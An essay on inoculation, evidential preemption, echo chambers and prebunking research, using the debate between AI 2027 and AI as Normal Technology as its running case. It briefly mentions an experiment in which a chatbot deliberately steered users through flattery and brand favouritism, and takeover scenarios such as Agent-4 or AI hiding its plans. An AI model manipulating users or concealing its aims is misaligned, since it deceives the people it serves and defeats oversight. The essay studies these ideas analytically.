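Many people who open *AI 2027* have already heard an argument that AI could take over, often a poor one from a film, a headline or someone mocking the idea. Inoculation requires only a weakened argument and an answer to it, so these readers may have become resistant without anyone intending it. Writers can also inoculate their audience deliberately, by telling them what the other side will say and why to ignore it. Both can lead to entrenchment, because readers learn to dismiss arguments they have never examined.

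### Weak versions met by accident

In *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027* (2025), describes how inoculation can happen by accident. He imagines someone telling a Christian that her religion is false because Jesus is a copy of the warrior god Mithras. She finds in a history book that this is untrue, and is then more sceptical of the next argument against her faith, even if it is a good one. The title refers to the mild disease that doctors once used to protect people against smallpox.

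Alexander worried more about people who debunk homeopathy, creationism and moon-landing hoaxes for fun. These beliefs never tempted them, so they get used to thinking that false beliefs are easy to spot. They say, for example, that no study has found homeopathy effective, but dozens have, many of them large double-blind trials, and it takes real work to find out what went wrong in them. Alexander agrees that homeopathy doesn't work, but he complains that its critics repeat their own side's claims without checking them and distrust anyone who asks for an open mind. Those habits do little harm against homeopathy, but they could do a lot in a dispute where the other side has a point.

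One commenter, Ken Arromdee, replied that "no evidence" ordinarily means "no good evidence". He added that if many doctors believed in homeopathy, homeopaths would mention it constantly, so their silence suggests that not many do. Alexander answered that people often can't say exactly what is wrong with the favourable studies, and that a smart homeopath could probably find equally plausible faults in the unfavourable ones. He doubted that reading about lizard people would spoil anyone's judgement on a dispassionate question in cosmology, but he worried about questions on which a person's family and friends all say the answer is obvious.

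On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, people call the effect "idea inoculation". Someone hears a hasty explanation of a complicated idea, remembers the poor version, and later mistakes a better explanation for the same thing. For example, a reader who has sensibly rejected the claim that robots will rise up because they will come to hate us may take Agent-4 in *AI 2027* for another hateful robot, although hatred plays no part in its goals. The same can happen with the slow view. A reader who has often heard that AI is only autocomplete, and has watched it do things no autocomplete could, may assume that Narayanan and Kapoor are making the same mistake.

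Experiments support part of this. After reading refutations of some arguments against a truism, McGuire's students found an attack that used different arguments less credible. But somebody else had written those refutations for them, while Alexander's Christian does her own research. In *Inoculation Theory*, a 2020 review for the US military, Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues report that most studies found people less protected when they had to write their own refutations.

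Another possibility is that people learn a skill. *Argument refutation training as explanation for the mechanism of resistance* (2025) proposed that an inoculation message works by showing readers how to refute an argument. Direct training in refutation produced more resistance than messages that only gave an example, and left people more confident that they could refute future attacks. That confidence is only useful if it tracks the quality of the arguments. Someone who has practised refuting claims about hateful robots may wrongly feel ready to refute *AI 2027*.

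Nobody seems to have tested idea inoculation on AI risk by giving people a poor case and then a good one. A poor case can also persuade people. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists failure to persuade among the drawbacks of bad arguments, at least when the speaker can't anticipate machine-learning researchers' usual objections. But it also describes people who are confused by the case for AI risk and end up believing its conclusions.

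Some discounting after a poor argument is reasonable, since people who have a good argument usually use it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a good argument for takeover exists, and that a newspaper columnist would have a 40 per cent chance of finding it if it did. If the columnist offers a poor argument, the reader's estimate should fall to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1), or about 38 per cent. If the same poor argument came from a researcher with a 90 per cent chance of finding the good one, her estimate should fall to 9 per cent. Idea inoculation becomes a mistake when she lowers her estimate as much after the columnist's argument as she should after the researcher's.

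### One page against a 40-minute film

Deliberate inoculation can work against a much longer message. In *Inducing Resistance to Conspiracy Theory Propaganda* (2013), John Banas and Gregory Miller tested fact-based and logic-based inoculation messages in an experiment with 312 participants. They used a 40-minute chapter of *Loose Change*, a film claiming that the US government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Kitsch and colleagues, a single page of text made the film less persuasive.

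In *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, Bessarabova, Banas and colleagues (2024) reused the materials with 171 students in the United States and 148 in Finland. Some read a page warning that they might come across a compelling film about the attacks, then rebuttals of the conspiracy theory. The others read about the history of sushi. Everyone then watched 30 minutes of the film. Inoculated students had a less favourable attitude to the film's position. The correlation between inoculation and resistance was 0.21, which corresponds to d = 0.43 if the groups were about equal in size, the same as the average effect Banas and Rains found across earlier studies. The effect did not differ clearly between the two countries.

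It is less clear how the page worked. Inoculated students felt more motivated to defend their views, but in the researchers' statistical model this explained a reduction of only 0.06 standard deviations in approval of the film, compared with 0.32 that none of the measured mental processes explained. Inoculated students also reported reasoning more carefully about what they had read, but this did not significantly explain their resistance. The difference in reasoning is unsurprising because the comparison group had read about sushi.

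Perhaps some viewers recognised the film as the one they had been told about. Bessarabova and colleagues note that Banas and Miller had found inoculation could work as a mental shortcut as well as through careful thought. A shortcut does no harm when the film is entirely false, but it would mislead viewers if the film contained sound evidence. Neither experiment included such a film.

Banas and Miller also tried metainoculation, which means warning people that someone will try to inoculate them. Their message explained how inoculation works and asked participants to consider both sides and think for themselves, but did not address the coming rebuttals. The inoculation that followed was less effective.

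The film was false and the inoculation was right, so the advice left people more exposed to a falsehood, even though the result sounds like a gain for independent thought. Asking people to hear both sides is better advice about AI, where both sides have a case, but an advocate could still use it tactically. The publisher of a takeover scenario might open by warning that critics will offer a weak version of its argument to make readers stop listening. A critic might then warn readers about that warning, before either had said anything about AI.

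Banas and Miller thought metainoculation could help doctors, teachers and officials whose audiences had already heard from less reputable sources. Inoculation works for whoever reaches the audience first, whether or not they are right. Bergland (2017) reports that researchers believe tobacco and fossil fuel companies used it to make the public doubt scientific findings.

### Warning people without giving a reason

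In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), the philosopher Endre Begby asks whether a person might be rational to ignore evidence because somebody warned her about it. In evidential preemption, a speaker makes a claim and warns the hearer that she will later meet evidence against it, suggesting that this evidence is misleading or that he has already taken it into account. The standard form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p".

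Begby gives the example of the American broadcaster Bill O'Reilly, who told viewers in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama and that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were automation and the cost of doing business. O'Reilly told viewers to expect the recession explanation without refuting it, which is how evidential preemption differs from a refutational defence.

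Begby argues that if a hearer has good reason to believe a speaker's claim, she also has good reason to think he based it on a large and representative sample of the evidence. His warning about what opponents will say is part of his assessment of that evidence, so the same reasons entitle her to accept it, unless she has some separate reason to doubt it. When opponents later say what he predicted, she can regard it as something he had already considered and rejected.

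He supports this with a point from probability theory. Other things being equal, the less likely evidence seemed beforehand, the more it can change a person's mind. A warning leads people to expect the opposing evidence, so that evidence should have less effect when it arrives.

If Begby is right, people can become closed to evidence without reasoning badly. He suggests that some people who grow up in a cult or closed community may have nothing wrong with their intellectual character, because dominant voices there prepared them for everything outsiders would say. He calls the exploitative use of this kind of preparation "epistemic grooming".

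Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, accepts that such warnings persuade people but denies that the warning itself gives them any reason to discount evidence. If you ask a stranger the time and she answers that it is 2 p.m., you believe her. If she instead says "other people may tell you it is 4 p.m., but I say it is 2", you should trust her *less*, because she has revealed that people disagree. Begby had anticipated cases like this and says they lack any plausible explanation for why others would get the time wrong, whereas in politics everyone expects opponents to mislead.

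Butzer replies with an example in which you ask a passer-by whether the US Supreme Court was right to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its earlier decision on abortion. The subject is as antagonistic as Begby's argument requires. Yet if she tells you what others will say and then gives her own view, you have no reason to discount the next person who disagrees with her. If you had asked a professor of constitutional law instead, you might reasonably ignore a contrary opinion in a bar, but you would be relying on his expertise, which you knew about before he warned you. If an equally eminent professor disagreed with him, the warning would not entitle you to disregard her.

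Butzer is persuasive about where a warning gets its force, but he and Begby are closer than this suggests. Begby starts with a hearer who already has reason to trust the speaker, and Butzer agrees that a trusted expert's word can justify ignoring some people. They disagree over whether the warning adds anything. The case of the two professors matters most for AI forecasts. A reader with no strong reason to rank Kokotajlo above Narayanan, or the reverse, cannot use either man's warning as a reason to ignore the other.

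### Echo chambers

C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, applies a related idea to groups in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). People in an epistemic bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps only because their friends all read the same things. People in an echo chamber may hear it often but have learned to distrust it.

Nguyen's account also begins with trust. People can check only a little of what they believe, so they have to rely on others and need some way to decide whom to trust. In an echo chamber, the group's beliefs include an explanation of why outsiders are dishonest or incompetent. When outsiders criticise the group, as its members predicted, the members trust one another more. Presenting outside arguments can therefore help someone in a bubble who hasn't heard them, but may make matters worse in an echo chamber.

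The step from a successful prediction to greater trust is the weakest. Butzer calls it absurd to believe the passer-by more because she correctly predicted that someone would disagree with her. Anyone with a controversial opinion can make that prediction, whether the opinion is true or false. A correct prediction is a reason to trust the speaker only if it would probably have failed had she been wrong. Nguyen can answer that people make this mistake anyway, but then it is harder to call them blameless.

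A further objection is that distrust is sometimes deserved. People who ignored the tobacco companies' reassurances about smoking believed the companies had a reason to mislead them, and they were right. To distinguish such people from members of an echo chamber, one has to look at the evidence for the distrust, such as how often the distrusted people have been wrong and whether they correct their mistakes.

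Someone who has read *AI 2027* and none of its critics is in a bubble at most, and a counter-scenario is the obvious remedy. It would help less if she had also come to believe that every sceptic is protecting an investment. The same is true of an admirer of *AI as Normal Technology* who has come to believe that people who warn of takeover are only advertising their products. These readers need a reason to trust the writer before the arguments can persuade them much.

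### What a warning does to the evidence

A worked example shows when a warning helps. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a fast takeover, within ten years, at 20 per cent. She then sees a chart showing that the tasks AI systems can complete keep getting longer. She thinks she would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing such a chart if a fast takeover were coming, and a 30 per cent chance if it were not. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

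(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 43 per cent.

Now suppose a critic had warned her that companies train their systems on short, well-defined tasks because these are easy to score, so she would probably see impressive charts in either future. If he persuades her to replace the 30 per cent with 80, her new estimate is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 per cent, which is only slightly higher than it was before she saw the chart.

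If 80 per cent is the right figure, the critic has kept her from overreacting. If 30 per cent is right, he has talked her out of a 21-point rise she should have made. In both cases she did the arithmetic correctly and showed the same resistance.

The effect also depends on how much she trusts him, as Butzer would expect. If she thinks he is as likely to be right as wrong about the figure, she should use 55 per cent, the average of 30 and 80. The chart then moves her to 29 per cent.

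The critic's warning makes the chart less surprising, since it raises her chance of seeing one from 42 per cent to 82. Begby's argument relies on this, but a warning can make evidence less surprising without weakening it. Suppose such charts were rarer to begin with, so that she had a 30 per cent chance of seeing one if a fast takeover were coming and a 10 per cent chance if not. Seeing one would still raise her credence in a fast takeover to 43 per cent. A friend then mentions that her newspaper has started to print three times as many of these charts, which raises the two chances to 90 and 30 per cent. She is now three times as likely to see a chart, but seeing one would still raise her credence to 43 per cent, because the friend's news was only about the newspaper. A warning weakens evidence only if it gives her reason to think the evidence is nearly as likely in one future as in the other,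 and "My opponents will show you a chart" gives her no such reason.

Finally, suppose the critic tells her that every chart, study and expert she will ever meet is part of the hype. If she believes him, she will expect to see the same evidence for a fast takeover whether or not one is coming, so her estimate will stay at 20 per cent for good. Someone on the other side could have the same effect by telling her that all reassuring evidence comes from AI systems that are hiding their plans. Nothing she learned afterwards could show her that either warning was wrong. Either warning might also make her distrust claims on every subject, an effect researchers can measure.

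Begby accepts some evidential preemption. He thinks it can guide people who lack the time or knowledge to sort through complicated evidence alone. A doctor might tell a new father that he will find stories online about babies who fell ill soon after a vaccination, and explain that so many babies are vaccinated that some will fall ill that week by coincidence. This warning is legitimate because it covers only one kind of evidence and gives a reason he can check. It would give him no excuse to ignore a careful study that found more illness among vaccinated babies than among similar unvaccinated ones.

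### Descriptions the other side would accept

A writer can avoid causing idea inoculation by describing the opposing view in terms its supporters would accept, but this is difficult. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

In November 2025, the two teams together published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk magazine's newsletter (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were among the co-authors. The article grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at which Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented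 their views.

The text lists eleven points of agreement. Most of them depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team accepts that AI will be broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if people build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all, and their framework will have failed or stopped being useful.

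They still disagree about whether that will happen, and the text describes the disagreement more precisely than either team's original work did. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will create strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models larger. They think developers would need a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* team expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI systems fully automate AI research, and thinks this is more likely than not to happen within a decade.

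*Common Ground* makes each side harder to caricature. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, each two to four years later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Both teams say they would not be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position also looks different from their opponents' summary of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes six theses to them, including that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" and that people can control AI well enough without alignment (training it to share our aims). In the joint text, the pair agree that alignment is unsolved and worth investing in, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They still put more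 weight on other means of control, which the *AI 2027* team expects to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. A reader who had prepared only for the six theses would be ready to answer a cruder position than the one in the joint text.

The text also contains, in effect, a warning from both sides that record scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, should not by themselves sway a reader much. Both teams expect AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so such scores are likely in either future. But the teams disagree about some of the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think that high scores are little guide to how easily AI could do the corresponding job, while the *AI 2027* team regards a few benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. In the worked example, this is a dispute over whether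 30 or 80 per cent is the better figure, and the reader at least learns that the figure is disputed.

No known experiment has tested whether people judge better after reading a description that both sides accept. There is reason to expect such a description to build less resistance to persuasion, since McGuire's theory calls for an argument too weak to convince, and the full-strength version might win the reader over. A writer who wants her to judge well can accept that, but one who wants to keep her on his side will be tempted to weaken the argument.

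The points of agreement can also mislead readers. Both teams could be wrong about them, and the teams' statement that they agree more than they disagree covers only the next few years. They say they disagree "wildly" about the long term, so a reader who remembered only the agreements might conclude that takeover was no longer in dispute. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for another kind of agreement by asking what people would need to benefit from AI. They propose arrangements that let humans keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build those arrangements. People with different forecasts can share these aims.

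The most useful thing a writer could add is what would change his mind. One reader asked both teams in a comment what they might observe in the next two or three years that would change their views most, and the teams have said they are working on measurements to distinguish the two futures early. Narayanan and Kapoor have already given part of an answer by acknowledging that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better one. Readers of a counter-scenario that included this acknowledgment would know which news from the laboratories they should not dismiss.

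## Telling better judgement from blanket scepticism

Researchers can distinguish better judgement from blanket scepticism only if they test people on sound claims as well as unsound ones, and some have left the sound ones out. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, covers only how credible people found misleading content and how likely they said they were to share it. Both outcomes would also improve if prebunking taught people to believe nothing.

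### Teaching techniques instead of answers

Technique-based prebunking teaches people to recognise common methods of manipulation on any subject, so its writer, unlike the writer of a refutational defence, doesn't need to know the coming arguments. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, give two reasons for this approach. Facts are often hard to establish, especially in politics, and false claims on very different subjects tend to use the same methods.

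Both reasons seem to apply to AI forecasts. One of the methods is the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. A reader who has learned about it might ask why OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 or fall behind China, and whether the United States and China could agree to slow down together. She could also question the claim that AI must be either a normal technology or science fiction. In both cases she would still have to find out whether a third option exists.

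The best-known lesson of this kind is the *Bad News* game, which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The player tries to gain followers while keeping her credibility above zero. She earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. A five-minute version about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*, teaches three techniques.

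In 2019, Roozenbeek and van der Linden asked about 14,000 *Bad News* players to rate the reliability of five news items before and after the game. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true items changed by at most 0.04. This looks like better judgement, but the study used only five items and had no comparison group that skipped the game.

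The 2022 study had comparison groups and more items. Roozenbeek and colleagues made five videos of about a minute and a half, each about one manipulation technique. Each video warns viewers about manipulation, explains the technique and gives a harmless, funny example, such as a scene from *Family Guy*. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these or a neutral video. They then rated ten social media posts, about half of which used the technique. The table gives the effect (d) on the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts.

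| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

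The videos improved people's ability to recognise a technique much more than their decisions about what to trust or share. When Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the emotional-language experiment a year later, all three effects were larger (0.67, 0.44 and 0.34) but ranked in the same order.

The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, they asked some viewers which technique a headline used, and compared 11,432 of their answers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. Viewers did better, but the effect was h = 0.09, where h measures the difference between two proportions. If about half of the comparison group answered correctly, that is a gain of four or five percentage points. The effect fell just short of 0.10, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest worth caring about. A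 gain this small could still matter when an advertisement costs little and reaches a million people, but it would hardly be noticeable in a single reader of *AI 2027*.

### Separating judgement from doubt

Signal detection theory measures judgement and general doubt separately. It grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator who reported every blip as a plane would never miss one but would raise constant false alarms. To judge his skill, his commanders needed to know how he responded to both real planes and static.

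For a reader, let H be the share of sound claims she accepts and F the share of unsound claims she accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the two standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discernment. It is zero when she accepts sound and unsound claims equally often, and rises as she gets better at distinguishing them. The second, c, measures response bias. It is positive when she tends to reject claims and negative when she tends to accept them.

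Consider a reader who accepts 70 per cent of sound claims and 40 per cent of unsound ones. The z values are 0.524 and −0.253, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or 0.78, and c is −½(0.524 − 0.253), or −0.14. The table compares her with two people who started out like her and then took different courses. (All the figures are invented.)

| Reader | Sound claims accepted (H) | Unsound claims accepted (F) | d′ | c | Correct answers if half the claims are sound |
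| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No course | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65% |
| Only more sceptical | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 64.5% |
| Better judgement | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.08 | 72.5% |

The sceptic accepts the fewest unsound claims, at 26 per cent, because he rejects more claims of every kind, including 15 more sound claims in every hundred. He has learned nothing about which claims to doubt, yet a researcher who counted only the unsound claims people accepted would rank him first.

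His scepticism could still be useful where few claims are sound. If only 10 per cent of the claims he meets are sound, he judges 72 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 70.5 per cent for the reader with better judgement. On these figures he does better whenever fewer than one claim in six is sound, which may be true of a spam folder. Nobody knows what proportion of arguments about AI takeover are sound, so anyone designing a course to make people reject more of them would be assuming that most are bad.

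Most people don't seem to need more doubt in general. Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 papers, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. In 298 of those results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. In 203, they made slightly more mistakes about true news than about false news, so making them more suspicious would tend to make them disbelieve even more true news.

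### Whether the games improve discernment

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied signal detection to studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. They looked for studies of fake-news games that had ratings of both true and false news and obtainable raw data. Five of the 41 papers they considered qualified. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true news but left them out of their main analysis or did not report them at all.

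Participants had rated items on seven-point scales, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a measure related to d′ that uses the whole scale. This measure is the area under a curve, which can be read as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The researchers measured bias from −1 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more scepticism.

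In a 2020 experiment, *Bad News* players' discernment rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily have been chance. Their bias rose from 0.07 to 0.24, a clear shift towards scepticism. In a 2021 experiment, *Go Viral!* players' discernment rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but the comparison group's also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86, perhaps because everyone took the test twice. The players' bias rose by 0.16 and the comparison group's by 0.03. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, when the true and false items were comparable, the games made people more sceptical without improving their discernment, and might even do harm.

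Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's figures are consistent with a small benefit. Average discernment rose in seven of the eight groups that played a game and fell in none. Among the five comparison groups, it rose in two, fell in two and stayed level in one. Most of the changes were tiny, and several groups had fewer than 100 people. The largest group, the 13,564 players from 2019, improved from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call this gain almost negligible, although it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

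A higher score for scepticism also doesn't prove that people rejected more sound claims. Suppose the first reader in the invented example still accepts 70 per cent of sound claims but now accepts 30 per cent of unsound ones instead of 40. Her d′ rises from 0.78 to 1.05, and her c rises from −0.14 to zero. She counts as more sceptical, but she rejects no more sound claims than before. Similarly, the 2019 players accepted about as many true items as before and fewer false ones. Researchers should therefore report H and F alongside d′ and c.

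In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) used much more data and reached the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall.

Stafford found the methods rigorous, and notes that the researchers registered their plans in advance and published their data and code. But he is concerned that all 33 experiments came from the extended research group that promotes inoculation. If the group tends to write false items with obvious, unrealistic signs of falsehood, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and repeating experiments with the same flaw would add little evidence.

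Stafford also points to an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, which found more scepticism and no better discernment. He presents it as a test of inoculation, but *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence about fact-checks and general media literacy tips. The study may therefore be weaker evidence about games and videos than his account suggests.

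### Why the pooled results differ

A 2025 preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, seems to support the critics. It reports that inoculation did not improve discernment but made people more likely to judge information false. The preprint is a network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 people. This method compares treatments, here including inoculation, media literacy lessons, accuracy prompts and payments, through the control groups they share.

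| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues | The network meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | Games, from five papers | Games and videos, 33 experiments | Many kinds of prebunking, 30 experiments |
| Method | Each study analysed separately | One hierarchical model for all experiments | One model comparing all treatments |
| Discernment after inoculation | No gain with comparable items | Better | No gain |
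| Scepticism after inoculation | Higher | No higher | Higher |

The preprint has less evidence about inoculation than one would expect from the figure of 30,530. According to its supplement, the main analysis includes 19,260 people, of whom only 729 received inoculation. Even the extended analysis, which adds tests at other times, includes only 2,711 people who received inoculation, plus 1,466 who received it with feedback.

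In the main analysis, inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.13 to 0.14. That interval includes small gains like that of the 2020 *Bad News* players, whose change from 0.73 to 0.75 equals about 0.09 in d′ if their judgements follow the usual bell curves. The effect on c was 0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21, so the evidence for more scepticism is also weak.

The preprint's scoring may also have affected the result. To calculate d′, the researchers had to convert ratings into "true" or "false". On scales with an odd number of points, they treated the middle answer as missing and removed participants with missing values. Overall, they lost about 28 per cent of participants. The *Bad News* studies used seven-point scales, on which an unsure person can choose 4. Learning when to be unsure is part of good judgement, but this method cannot measure it.

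Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates the effect in each experiment together with the average across all of them. Such a model can detect a gain too small for any single experiment to establish, which may explain why they found a gain and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham mostly did not. It does not solve the problem of shared test items.

Simchon and colleagues have by far the most data on inoculation itself, and their result makes a small average gain more likely than not. It is uncertain whether people would show the same gain on material that other researchers chose. In June 2025, Pfänder and Altay were working on their own signal-detection meta-analysis and considered it unclear whether such treatments helped people discriminate or only made them more sceptical.

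The preprint's clearest positive result came from financial incentives, not inoculation. The incentives raised d′ by 0.20 (interval 0.09 to 0.31) and left c almost unchanged. If money alone improves people's judgement, they must already have been able to judge better but not been trying hard enough.

### Recognising a technique and judging a claim

Some posts in the 2022 video experiments used a manipulation technique and others did not. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that the manipulative posts were not always false, so someone could do well on the test without being better at telling truth from falsehood. For example, a person could spot the emotional language in a true report of a famine and still believe a dull paragraph of invented statistics.

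Pennycook and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments, with 7,286 participants, on inoculation against emotional manipulation. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), inoculation helped people identify the technique, but it improved their ability to tell true from false only when it came with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether a claim is true.

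The result makes sense if inoculation teaches people to notice emotional language and the prompt reminds them to judge whether an item is true. It may also explain the disagreement over the games, because recognising a technique is enough to get the right answer when only the false items use the techniques, but not when some true items are emotional too.

People may also fail to use the skill when nobody asks them to. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that most evidence comes from asking people directly whether a post is manipulative. They studied emotional content in a social media feed, where people have to notice the techniques unprompted, and found that inoculation had limited benefits.

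People can also become better at resisting manipulation without becoming better at recognising it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People who received no help followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent, but only when people didn't have to write a reply to them. Explaining the techniques beforehand produced no significant reduction. Eighty per cent of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who got the effective warnings were no more likely to flag one. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from prebunking.

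### Teaching the playbook with a reminder

The "playbook" study by Guo and colleagues, dated October 2026, combined a lesson in techniques with a reminder. Other researchers had usually chosen the techniques themselves, but Guo and colleagues used a language model to help them find the persuasion strategies in 214,646 professionally fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of the claims.

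They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. Those given the full briefing learned about the 13 groups, practised identifying them and read that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false. The other participants got only the lesson, only the reminder, an accuracy prompt or nothing. Each person rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and an AI system had written the 13 false ones.

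The main measure was the difference between a person's average ratings for true and false claims. The full briefing increased this difference by 0.23 points compared with no briefing (d = 0.15), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A secondary measure, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, rose from 76 to 80 per cent (p = 0.047 before any correction for multiple comparisons).

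| Claims | Increase in the gap between true and false ratings, full briefing against none | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On topics unfamiliar to the participant | 0.42 | 0.03 to 0.80 |
| On familiar topics | 0.04 | −0.43 to 0.50 |

Guo and colleagues had planned to test whether the effect depended on familiarity, and it did (p = 0.0004). They suggest that people who don't know the facts rely more on how a claim is presented, so a lesson about presentation helps them most. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have changed their answers. Also, 85 per cent of people in the groups that had to learn the strategies finished, compared with 92 per cent of the rest, so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

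The evidence against blanket scepticism is stronger. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, while the full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23. This is the desired pattern, but the effect is small, and the trial tested only false claims that an AI system had made up and true claims that news outlets and official sources had confirmed.

The reminder may prevent the damage. Guo and colleagues also gave the lesson to language models and asked them to rate claims as if they were particular people. Without the reminder, the lesson lowered one model's ratings of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its ratings of false ones. That model's judgement improved when the reminder was included. A second model did well with or without it, and the human experiment did not detect the same harm, so it isn't clear that people need the reminder.

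Such a reminder would be easy to include when introducing an AI scenario. *AI 2027* uses fear, vivid detail and a famous forecaster's record, all of which appear in the playbook. A reader who has just learned to notice these techniques could take them as evidence that Agent-4 is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay draws authority from their reputation as computer scientists and from their university, and she could dismiss it for that just as easily. The reminder would bring her back to whether training could give an AI system the wrong goals, which she can't judge from the style of either text.

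### Forecasts without an answer key

All of these measures require someone to know which claims are sound. For an argument about the future, an experimenter can sometimes ensure this by writing two versions of a passage about extrapolating a curve, one with correct arithmetic and one with a planted error, and testing whether readers accept the correct version more often. That would measure how well readers check reasoning, but not whether their expectations about the future are right.

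Another method uses predictions whose deadlines have passed. Readers give each prediction a probability, and the experimenter calculates a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the predictions. An event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. A reader who gives an event 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happened and 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

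The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honesty. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 100 per cent instead, she can expect 0.30.

But a Brier score can still reward blanket doubt if the test contains mostly claims that failed. Imagine ten dated claims about AI. Before reading anything, a group gives 60 per cent on average to the claims that later come true and 50 per cent to those that don't. One text makes people subtract 20 points from everything. Another makes them raise the first figure to 70 and lower the second to 30. (For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same answers.)

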